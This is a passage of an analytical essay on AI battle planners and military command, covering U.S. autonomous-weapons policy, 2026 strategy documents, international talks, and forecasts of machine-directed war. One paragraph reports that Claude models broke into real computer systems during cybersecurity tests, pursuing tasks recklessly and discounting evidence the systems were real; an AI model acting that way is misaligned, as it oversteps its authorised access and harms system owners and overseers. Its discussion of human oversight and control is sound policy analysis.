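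The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous system engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. "That tank platoon by the bridge" is a specific group, but "any tank of this model" is not. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with having a human "in the loop" and operator-supervised autonomous weapons with having a human "on the loop."

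Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defences against incoming missiles are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in urgent cases. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must both undergo realistic tests against enemies who adapt, which would address one of the main weaknesses of the simulated battles described earlier.

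But the directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The next table applies the directive's definitions to four possible planners. The classifications are a plain reading of the text, not official rulings.

| What the planner does | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Ranks courses of action for a commander | Outside the directive |
| Replans the battle and sends orders to human units, which do the firing | Probably outside the directive |
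| Forms part of an armed system and proposes targets, which an operator approves one by one | Semi-autonomous weapon: tests but no senior review |
| Picks targets for armed drones, which attack without further approval | Autonomous weapon: tests and, in most cases, senior review |

The second row shows the biggest gap. A machine could direct a whole battalion without an officer approving its plan and receive less scrutiny under this directive than a single drone that picks its own target. Other rules on command would presumably prevent a machine from doing this. A Pentagon lawyer could also argue that a planner is part of a weapon system, since the military's dictionary defines a weapon system to include related equipment. But that argument is weak for a planner that serves an entire headquarters, because the weapons work without it.

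CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close much of this gap by treating the software that links finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. Arizona Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in a June letter how a revised directive would prevent friendly-fire incidents involving autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons, and systems that recommend targets. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders cannot tell how it has treated borderline cases.

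### The January 2026 strategy and later changes

The American AI strategy of 9 January 2026 promotes the kind of software that the directive barely covers. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, announced seven leading projects in the strategy. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* lists the Pacific and Southern Commands among the project's partners.

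The unclassified strategy contains no rule about which planning decisions a person must make. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants suppliers' latest models in service within 30 days of public release. Under Directive 3000.09, a substantial change to an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms can require a new senior review, but planning software that the directive doesn't cover could change models every month without one.

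Hegseth also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so in principle the board might be able to waive parts of it, which is one reason a law would be stronger. Under the strategy, AI projects are judged partly by how much people use them and how quickly they enter service. Both are easy to measure, but a headquarters could raise its usage figures without making better decisions.

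The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, orders an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the 2023 edition still appears to be the latest published. The memorandum requires AI that people can control, but it defines control as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a person on the loop would meet the definition. It also holds commanders accountable, but in a paragraph about free speech, surveillance and civil liberties rather than attacks.

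Targeting doctrine may be moving the same way. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) reports that an April revision of joint doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This account comes from a technology company, so it is weak evidence for the exact wording. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) confirms that the service has updated its own targeting doctrine to match the revised joint publication. It mentions new requirements for reducing civilian harm, but not the wording Wondrasek quotes.

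Congress is considering firmer rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft of the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would write the human-judgment standard and the senior reviews into law, and require operators to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. Systems would also have to record their target-selection data and logic. These records would help the Pentagon say whether AI had played a part in particular strikes, which it could not do in Iraq. The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would not ban its use for choosing nuclear targets.

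The Senate's text would also require "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) traces that phrase to a provision from Senator Mark Kelly. Because the Senate's text deals with military AI as well as autonomous weapons, it might reach some planners, depending on how the final law defines the systems it covers. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong limits.

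### International talks and China's position

No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons or AI planners. The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where government experts have drafted a text that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate based on that draft, and the experts were due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states want regulation or a ban.

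Even a successful treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover software that only recommends actions. The texts that do cover it are voluntary. The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, and a series of summits has produced others. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles that affirmed human responsibility. The United States and China did not endorse them, and Project Ploughshares describes both as apparently disengaged from many of these efforts.

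Allies also have different standards. The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners. Britain uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", while the United States refers to appropriate judgment. A combined headquarters could therefore use the same AI planner under several policies.

China's government says that people must keep control of weapon systems and be able to suspend them at any time. It has also called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five characteristics in a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks: they are lethal, they act without human control throughout a task, nobody can stop them once they start, they strike indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, a working off switch is enough to exempt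 it. A planner that recommends attacks to an officer would fall far outside the definition, and so would the National Defence University's virtual commander. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not cover conventional campaigns.

### Limits set by a supplier

When governments do not prohibit a use of AI, the company that makes the model may still try to restrict it. Hegseth's January strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. This conflicted with Anthropic's two limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement on 26 February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes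 military decisions, and offered to work with it to improve reliability.

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote the same day that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. But he insisted on access for all lawful purposes and said no company would dictate operational decisions. The next day, President Trump told agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using the company's technology, and Hegseth then ordered the supply-chain risk designation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

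The Pentagon and Anthropic stated similar aims for weapons and disagreed mainly about who should set the limit. Directive 3000.09 permits an autonomous weapon that passes review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive, so a contract allowing "any lawful use" would have left that limit largely to the Pentagon. Pentagon officials reasonably objected that a commander should not discover during a war that a supplier's contract forbids something the law allows. Amodei's argument was about reliability. A lawful weapon can still be unreliable, and a supplier may understand its reliability better than the customer does. Neither of Anthropic's limits would have stopped Claude from drafting a battle plan for an officer to approve.

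The June memorandum took the Pentagon's side. It requires safeguards, through contracts or other means, to prevent companies from disabling, degrading or materially changing a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. It also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but allows waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as aimed at suppliers that want to restrict how the government uses their products.

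### What a signature secures

As suppliers loosen their limits, much depends on the requirement that a person approve an attack. Deptula, the retired general, told Task & Purpose that "the standard that matters" is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate judgment over force. Requiring a signature is a practical way to apply that standard. The person signing can refuse, ask for another plan or call a lawyer, and the prospect of a court martial gives them a reason to do so when something looks wrong. Commanders have long signed plans whose details they could not check, because their staffs were too large and they had too little time, yet few people conclude that the staff was in command. A signature is also easy to inspect afterwards, unlike judgment. This is a good argument for requiring one, even if the commander cannot understand the software.

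Critics reply that the comparison with a staff fails. A commander knows which of his officers tend to be careless, can question their reasons, and shares responsibility with them. Project Ploughshares cites researchers who found that a system offering one option, or very few, makes it hard to choose anything else. It also describes a bias towards action, which leads people to act even when doing nothing would be better. A ranked list of strikes does little to correct that bias. At the September hearing that Oliverio reported, witnesses warned that AI also leaves people less time to intervene. In the Minab school strike, according to Global Security Review, people validated the target with satellite images and intelligence reviews, and still approved it.

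On this view, a signature mainly identifies someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. But a court may not find that person liable. Commanders can be criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they should have known about and failed to prevent, but software is not a subordinate. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander was at fault for relying on the software, which would be difficult if it had been right in the previous hundred cases.

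As defenders of the commander's signature argue, a commander who can refuse an attack has real power over it. But the power to refuse protects much less against a planner with a bad objective, because each plan may look reasonable even if the plans together favour killing over taking the crossing. The law requires judgement about each attack, and Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve certain weapons, but neither expressly requires a commander to sign off on the weights that determine what the planner recommends.

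## Analysts who expect humans to set the objectives and little else

Some defence writers expect that goals, weights and limits will soon be nearly all that commanders decide in a major war. Most of them argue from the speed of machines, in four steps:

1. Software will fight faster than people can think.
2. A side that pauses for human approval will lose to a side that does not.
3. Each side will therefore let its machines decide during the battle.
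4. People will therefore have to give all their directions before the battle starts.

If the argument is right, an attrition objective becomes more dangerous, because nobody could correct a badly chosen weight once the fighting had begun.

### Battlefield singularity and hyperwar

Chen Hanghui of China's Nanjing Army Command College described an early version of this view in March 2016. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017) reports that he and some other Chinese military thinkers anticipate a "singularity" in war, when the human mind can no longer keep up with combat. Machines would then do most of the fighting. People would remain as planners, administrators and commanders, and would hold ultimate authority without taking part in each decision. This puts them on the loop, so Chen's version accepts the first step but does not go as far as the fourth.

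John Allen, a retired U.S. Marine general, and Amir Husain, founder of the AI company SparkCognition, went further in a 2017 article described in C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017). They call their version "hyperwar". Their book extract *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting to the reality* defines it as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In hyperwar, people give broad instructions, and machines then make thousands of decisions with no further input.

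Husain and Allen argue that people tire and can make only so many decisions, while software is cheap to copy and needs no rest. Machines could also mass a force at one point before the enemy could reinforce it, then scatter and repeat this elsewhere. Under Lanchester's square law, this tactic would give them an advantage. Husain had a company to promote, and Allen sat on its board, according to the author note to another article they wrote together.

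Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, also expects a battlefield singularity, but thinks it will arrive slowly. According to Rodriguez (2025), who interviewed him, he thinks the incentives for speed will push people out of the loop over decades. She writes in her summary that the world is "inching" towards this point, while CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) uses the word "hurtling".

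### Machines that direct soldiers

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, the ethicists Sparrow and Henschke (2023) reach a similar conclusion with an argument that depends less on speed. Scharre had compared teams of people and machines to centaurs, with a human head on a horse's body. They expect minotaurs, with a bull's head on a human body, because AI is better at choosing targets than robots are at crossing mud, clearing a building or loading a gun. Amazon's warehouses already work this way. Software selects and locates the items, and people fetch them.

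An infantry squad could become a minotaur without anyone ordering the change. Suppose a soldier's headset marks a figure at a window as a threat. If the headset has usually been right and uses data from drones the soldier cannot see, questioning its advice may endanger the whole squad. Sparrow and Henschke expect such advice to come to carry the same weight as orders. If so, the third step of the argument from speed could happen through habit, without a policy that anyone could debate.

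In the long run, these analysts can imagine an AI general, with civilian leaders setting the nation's war aims. They write that machines would already direct operations better than people if war were only a matter of moving units on a screen or maximising a score. The obstacle is that simulations do not yet represent weapons, units and terrain accurately. An AI general would have to be trained in a simulator, so simulators that leave out morale and supply are a problem for this forecast too.

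Sparrow and Henschke are uneasy about the future they predict because a machine that sends people to their deaths seems to treat them as mere tools. They concede that human generals sometimes do the same. They suggest that governments consider whether an international ban on machine-directed teams, or on some uses of them, is desirable or even feasible. Better robots would weaken their argument for keeping soldiers under machine direction, but only because an army could then replace the soldiers too.

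### Lacey's last order

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, takes the argument furthest. In his August 2026 essay, he predicts that after 2030 AI will entirely control at least the most decisive early battles, and that any armed force that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. He also argues that officers will need to understand war more deeply than ever, because they will have to write down what they know before the fighting starts.

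He thinks this will happen even if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every mental task, is slow to arrive. He writes that war is "always and everywhere a matter of mathematical attrition", especially between machines, which cannot suddenly lose their will or confidence.

His scenario opens with software agents attacking the enemy's computers and satellites while defending their own side's. Thousands of swarms follow, each with thousands of drones. Some drones are sent only to be shot down and report what hit them. The next few million attack the defences that the first ones exposed and open corridors for missiles and aircraft. Throughout, the system analyses what has worked and reprograms itself. By the end of the first day, it may fight ten times better than at the start.

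Lacey gives two examples of how the system would decide. In the first, a swarm of 10,000 drones has ten targets and loses 1,000 drones on the first target, so a tactical agent reassigns some of the other 9,000. In the second, if losses in the Taiwan Strait become exceedingly heavy, a higher agent may bring in forces from other regions, or abandon the Strait and look for better opportunities elsewhere.

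The two decisions are very different, because leaving the Strait could mean giving up Taiwan, which might be what the war is about. The agent could make that choice sensibly only if somebody had already told it how many losses the Strait is worth. The battalion's software needed the same kind of figure for the river crossing, but here the stakes are so large that no designer or general has the authority to set it alone.

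Lacey would put everything in the commander's intent, a document he expects to run to tens of thousands of pages. Officers and AI would draft it together, test it in thousands of simulations and revise it as weapons and enemies changed. It would be the commander's only order to the machines, and would guide every decision from the start of the war to the end. The machines would follow it "ruthlessly and without moral or humane considerations", so it would have to state every moral limit that earlier war plans left to human judgement.

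A 30,000-page statement of intent would be closer to a very detailed order than to intent in the usual sense. Field Marshal Slim could draft his intention personally because subordinates who understood it would fill the gaps, whereas this document would have to include those details. Reading it at two minutes a page would take 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, and the staff would be revising it in the meantime. The commander would sign it without having read most of it, and would depend on AI to check that it was consistent.

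A last order also leaves nobody to respond to new events. Suppose the enemy's government offers a ceasefire six hours into the war. The order could tell the machines to stop if the offer is genuine, but somebody has to judge whether it is. Lacey lets higher-level agents override lower ones but mentions no person who could stop them all.

He does keep three jobs for people. The first is deciding to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war. But he wants machines to respond without permission if the enemy attacks first, and in his scenario their response includes massive attacks within seconds. A false alarm could therefore lead the machines to start a war without the human decision he calls for.

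The second job is writing the intent. The third is the ground fighting that may follow if the loser refuses to accept defeat or both sides run out of drones and missiles. Lacey adds that AI may prove brittle outside its training data, which is another reason to keep a well-trained human force. These reservations are sensible, but they fit badly with "mathematical attrition", because the arithmetic does not account for an enemy's will to keep fighting after losing the exchange, as North Vietnam did.

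### Scale AI's commander on the loop

Lacey thinks only one major paper, Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), comes close to describing how much will change, but he criticises it for keeping people on the loop. In the paper, AI agents interpret events and propose responses, while people "set intent, apply judgment, and own the risk". Commanders supervise and step in for the most important decisions.

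The paper proposes varying the machines' freedom by type of mission. They might have a lot of freedom when an action is urgent, tightly bounded or largely reversible. Choosing individual people as targets, fighting in cities and taking steps that could escalate a war would probably need a direct human decision, "even at some cost in tempo". Systems cut off by jamming would have to follow rules people had set earlier.

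Scale AI sells such systems. It holds the prototype contract for Thunderforge, an AI planning system that American commands in the Pacific and Europe are testing. The paper urges the Pentagon to turn prototypes like Thunderforge into permanently funded programmes. A supplier gains if generals believe both that speed is urgent and that they will stay in charge. A shorter Scale AI brief, *Agentic Warfare*, calls for a permanent human role because "AI is unreliable without humans". The company also trains and tests AI models, so it has a commercial reason to make that argument too.

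The idea of varying the machine's freedom has some practical support. In 2020 the Pentagon's Joint AI Center tested software that looked for intruders on security cameras. It was at least as accurate as human guards in bright daylight and full darkness, but much worse at dawn and dusk. The center advised bases to halve the number of guards when the software worked well and, when it did not, to use the maximum number or even switch the software off. Testers could learn when the software failed because days and nights repeat, but they can't test a planner in repeated wars over Taiwan.

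### Which decisions need machine speed

Lacey replies to Scale that a force will be shattered if it slows down for people. That is true for some decisions and plainly false for others. The next table uses invented figures to show the range.

| Decision | Time available | What a five-minute pause costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at a missile 15 km from a ship, approaching at 300 metres a second | 50 seconds | The ship |
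| Strike a rocket launcher that will drive away in ten minutes | 10 minutes | Half the time available |
| Send a brigade to a crossing 40 km away, at 20 km an hour | A two-hour march | A march about 4% longer |
| Attack a city | Days or weeks | Almost nothing |

Armed forces long ago accepted the argument from speed for the first row. As Scale points out, defensive systems such as Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx, once switched on, can engage incoming weapons faster than any chain of command could. Large drone attacks and electronic warfare raise the same problem of speed. Cyberattacks may best support Lacey's argument, since software can attack and repair networks without waiting for aircraft or vehicles to move.

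A city, on the other hand, stays in place, so faster drones do not shorten the time available to decide whether to attack it. An attack may affect the people who live there for decades.

Lacey could answer that if machines settle the whole war in an hour, somebody has to make even the largest choices within that hour. This is a serious point when each side fears losing its missiles and aircraft on the ground. But a commander could decide in advance which targets always need a fresh human decision, and hold back the weapons meant for them. The force would lose some striking power at the start, but its leaders would keep control of the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

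### Munitions, fuel and distance

The second step assumes that a pause does more harm than the mistakes it prevents. Software may choose a target in a microsecond, but a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs about an hour to cross the Taiwan Strait, which is roughly 150 kilometres wide. Ten minutes of human review before launch would lengthen the attack from 60 minutes to 70. Review during the flight would add no delay, as long as the drones could still receive orders. Lacey would send some command agents along with the swarms in case communications fail. A missile travelling at 1.7 kilometres a second would cover the same distance in about 90 seconds, so any careful review would have to come before launch.

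Supplies limit the pace even more. Lacey notes that Ukraine makes eight million drones a year. If his first two waves used three million drones each, they would consume nine months of that output. He thinks American industry could make hundreds of millions. Even at 100 million a year, replacing the six million would take about 22 days. Husain and Allen expect machines to simplify logistics immensely, but they still list energy and ammunition as things the machines need.

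A war like the one Lacey describes would therefore probably come in very fast bursts with long gaps between them, unless the first burst decided it. During the gaps, people would have days or weeks to rewrite the intent, change the weights or negotiate. The war in Iran also made the Pentagon want to plan around its stock of munitions. Lacey expects horrific attrition to exhaust both sides' drones and missiles. If it does, the "last order" would stand only until the first pause, when people could issue another.

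### Whether the race forces each side to delegate

Suppose both sides would rather keep human approval, but each fears that the other will drop it. Let a side that delegates alone gain an advantage of a points, at the other's expense. Let each side's delegation also create a risk of accidental escalation that costs both of them c points. One's own result is then:

| | Enemy keeps human approval | Enemy delegates |
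|---|---|---|
| Own side keeps human approval | 0 | −a − c |
| Own side delegates | a − c | −2c |

If a is 5 and c is 3, each side does better by delegating whatever the enemy does, so both delegate and end up with −6 each. Both would have ended up with 0 if they had kept human approval. If c is 6 instead, delegating makes a side worse off whatever the enemy does, so neither has a reason to do it.

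Competition can therefore force delegation, as the third step claims, but only when the advantage of delegating exceeds the risk. Whenever competition does force it, both sides would gain from an agreement not to delegate. The risk is probably small for a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea and enormous for a system that can attack another country's nuclear forces, so one rule for all military AI would make little sense.

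Enforcing an agreement would be hard. Inspectors can count missiles, but an army could remove an approval step from its software in seconds, and its enemy might find out only in battle. Another obstacle, according to Rong and Hu (2025) in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, is that a state's weapons deter less if it refuses to give AGI the authority to fire, so it may want its enemies to believe that it has delegated that authority. They also warn that if AGI favours the attacker, the best defence becomes striking first, which makes war more likely.

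Rong and Hu, who teach at the Chinese military college that built the virtual commander, conclude in the armed forces' official newspaper that AI must remain subject to human control. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, an American study of Chinese military writing, finds that most authors expect people to stay in command of autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level, but to have only limited control at the tactical level. The journalist Stephen Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. According to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Chinese military researchers think AI-enabled battlefield command is a long way off.

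Kania explains that China might hesitate to give machines command authority because its senior officers are reluctant to delegate even to human subordinates, and because the Communist Party could see such a machine as a threat to its own authority. But a general who distrusts his junior officers may prefer software. Published articles do not bind a government in wartime, and a minority of Chinese writers expect more from machines. Still, the Chinese literature gives little support to the claim that the United States must remove people from command because China is about to.

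### When the machines might arrive

Lacey bases his urgency on forecasts by the heads of AI companies, most of whom expect AGI by about 2030. He says that doubling the most pessimistic forecast gives 2035. He places that date within the Pentagon's next five-year budget, although it was about nine years away when he wrote. He also suggests that an AI with general ability in warfare alone "may arrive before Christmas", but offers no test for recognising it.

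The AI Futures Project, an outside forecasting group, also moved towards earlier dates during 2026. The group wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, which Lacey praises for its accuracy so far. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's next update moved its forecasts only slightly earlier.

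The group made a much larger change in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026. All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is their estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one AI company.

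If they are right, the objection that AI cannot plan well enough will soon be out of date, and Scharre's "decades" will prove far too long an estimate of when machines will be able to do it. But these are forecasts of ability, and armies adopt software slowly. Scale complains that moving a Pentagon pilot project into a regular programme takes two years or more, and that only one major new AI programme has managed it in nearly a decade. A war could shorten that delay. Better AI would also design better drones and factories, though it could not build them overnight, and it could not tell a president how many lives Taiwan is worth. The shorter forecasts may matter most for arms control, because if they are right, governments have little time to agree on limits before the advantage of delegating grows.

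Lacey's scenario also needs machines that interpret the intent correctly. He recognises the danger of misinterpretation and wants officers to learn how to prevent it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. Testing the planner thoroughly before a war would reduce this risk. But Lacey's system reprograms itself as it fights, so by the first evening it would be carrying out the order with software that the staff had not tested.

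## Analysts who expect human command to last

Many other analysts think commanders will keep making decisions after the fighting starts. Some expect AI to shrink the headquarters around a human commander. Others expect it to make human judgement more valuable, or think command needs a kind of reasoning that machines cannot do. These views do not by themselves refute the argument from speed, since an army could need its commander's judgement and still lose because it came too late.

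### Smaller staffs under a human commander

Most Western headquarters divide their staff into numbered sections, such as personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics, a system that goes back to Napoleon's armies. In *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a report for CSIS, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) propose replacing it with a few officers and many AI agents. Jensen explains in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) that headquarters grew to handle more information and more kinds of warfare, until coordinating the staff became a problem in itself. Large command posts are also easy to find. An image with his article maps the electronic emissions of an American brigade in training and shows its command posts in bright red.

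The report compares three designs, each borrowed from a different social theorist:

| Design | How the agents work | What people do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked Staff | One agent for each function, such as intelligence or logistics | A small team works with each agent and reviews its output | It may fail if the links between agents break |
| Relational Staff | Rival clusters of agents each produce a whole plan within seconds | The commander, or a few officers, compare the plans | It depends on the skill and survival of those few people |
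| Adaptive Staff | Planning and operations agents keep correcting each other | A small staff steers the planning agent and the commander decides | Constant revision can delay or fragment the effort |

In the Relational Staff, a commander might ask one cluster of agents for a defence that wears enemy forces down as they move through narrow ground, and another for an attack that hits them before they are ready. Attrition is then one of several options, which the commander can turn down, and the software does not apply it to every plan. This seems a sensible way to use a planner with an attrition objective. But the commander has to know what to ask for, and Jensen and Strohmeyer concede that a leader without enough experience and education will struggle with this.

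The researchers tested the staff designs against three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a large missile and air strike, and an amphibious landing. They loaded more than 200 texts on social theory, staff history and American and Chinese doctrine into Donovan, a Scale AI product. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini then described how each staff would perform and gave it a score. About ten experienced officers discussed the results at each of three workshops.

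| Campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Missile and air strike | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Published overall average | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The overall averages for the Networked and Relational staffs match their scores in the three campaigns. The Adaptive Staff's published average is 4.39, but its campaign scores average 4.23, so at least one published figure is probably wrong. The Adaptive Staff ranks first overall either way. Jensen wrote in Asia Times that it "outperformed alternatives in each case". That is true of the three language models' overall ratings but not of every campaign, because the Relational Staff scored highest in the landing.

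A bigger problem is that language models scored descriptions of hypothetical headquarters, and no staff did any planning. Each design received 90 scores and the differences were statistically significant, but this shows only that the same three models consistently scored the same description highest. The models did not score the existing Napoleonic staff, so no measured comparison supports the report's finding that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster" than traditional ones. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative".

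The choice of judges matters more because the report's backers have an interest in its conclusions. In the CSIS edition, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer disclose that the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office supported the work and that Strohmeyer is Scale AI's director of agentic warfare and strategy. The report recommends that the same office run a multiyear series of experiments. Scale AI advertises that its agents cut decision time from days to minutes, and the report makes that claim in almost the same words.

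Better evidence for small staffs comes from the Army exercises in which a small targeting cell matched a far larger one, though they covered only one function of a headquarters. Supervising agents may also take more people than the designs allow for. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, wants officers to treat agents as subordinates, under a human commander who owns every authority and risk. He has tried this at home with dozens of agents that search for cheap computer hardware. He notes that in one set of tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander can usually assume that an officer who plans a good river crossing can also read a timetable, but somebody has to check each of an agent's skills separately.

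### Why cheap prediction makes judgement more valuable

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, expect armies that adopt AI to become more complex, not leaner. They argue from economics that machine learning makes statistical prediction cheaper, and that when one thing becomes cheaper, the things needed alongside it become more valuable. Georgia Tech, where Lindsay teaches, summarises their account of a decision as data, prediction, judgement and action. At the river crossing, drone footage is data, an estimate that the attackers will lose eight vehicles is a prediction, and deciding that the crossing is worth that loss is judgement.

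Plans A and B from the earlier river-crossing example show why better predictions make this judgement matter more. Scored on losses alone, the costlier Plan A is 2.5 points better if a friendly loss costs half a point, and 1 point worse if it costs a full point. Suppose the software's estimate of the gap between the plans has a random error, with the standard deviation shown in the first column:

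| Error in the estimated gap | Chance of choosing A if a friendly loss costs 0.5 | Chance of choosing A if it costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 60% | 46% |
| 0.5 points | Almost 100% | 2% |

Better predictions give whoever sets the weight far more power over the battle, even though that person's job has not changed. When predictions are poor, the choice is close to random at either weight, but when they are good, the weight decides it almost every time.

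Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI needs good data and clear judgement, and that both may be lacking in war. Enemies hide their units and build decoys, and allies often disagree about what they are fighting for. An attrition objective is clear, but it may be clear because somebody picked the part of the war that was easiest to count. Westmoreland's headquarters had a fairly clear measure in the number of enemy killed. Better predictions would have helped it find and kill more of them, but would not have made that number a better measure of whether North Vietnam was ready to stop. Gallitelli's objection to casualty counts therefore becomes more pressing as the software improves.

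Goldfarb and Lindsay also conclude, in the abstract that Mind Matters' *Study* (2022) reprints, that armed forces will need more organisation to manage data and judgement, and that enemies will attack both. They had already called human judgement a strategic liability as well as a strength in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). Jensen and Strohmeyer share this concern, warning that China might blackmail or assassinate the few officers on whom a Relational Staff depends, perhaps before a war begins.

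It is too early to say whether headquarters will shrink or grow. *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) reports that NATO declared its version of Maven fully operational in August 2026 and that some 550 people used it at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre. That is not a small staff, but nobody knows how many people the same work would have needed without Maven. A targeting cell could also shrink while the army around it hires people to maintain the software, clean the data and test the models.

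Anthony King, a British scholar of war, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of command. In a line that Wilcox and Metcalf quote, he describes the modern commander as "the gravitational centre of a multiverse" rather than the top of a hierarchy. Generals already share much of their decision-making with deputies, staff officers and partners, and King argues in his 2025 book *AI, Automation, and War* that AI will assist these command teams without replacing them. This fits how armies use Maven today, though a team could still hand over more of its work to AI each year without anyone deciding to replace the team.

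A critic of Goldfarb and Lindsay could reply that machines may be able to predict judgement itself. Software that had studied a general's past decisions might estimate, usually correctly, how many vehicles she would give up for the crossing. M.L.R. Smith, in the Military Strategy Magazine essay, agrees that judgement becomes more important as machine intelligence becomes abundant, but leaves open whether it must remain human. Part of the answer is that a decision needs authority as well as accuracy. Software might correctly predict how a citizen would vote, but no democracy would count the prediction as a vote. This is a reason to keep people in charge of aims and losses, but it doesn't show that they will stay in charge, because a government could still choose to delegate its authority.

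### Whether command needs a kind of reasoning that machines lack

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, make the boldest claim. They argue that predictions of AI making command decisions are "dangerously wrong" because war and machine learning use different kinds of logic, and that more data or computing power will not fix this. Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of inference, all of which a staff might use at the river:

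- Deduction applies a rule. The bridge holds 40 tonnes and the tank weighs 60, so the tank cannot use it.
- Induction extends a pattern. The enemy has counterattacked after each of the last ten landings, so it will probably counterattack after this one.
- Abduction guesses at an explanation. The enemy's guns have gone quiet, perhaps because they are out of shells, or because they are moving, or because somebody wants the battalion to start crossing.

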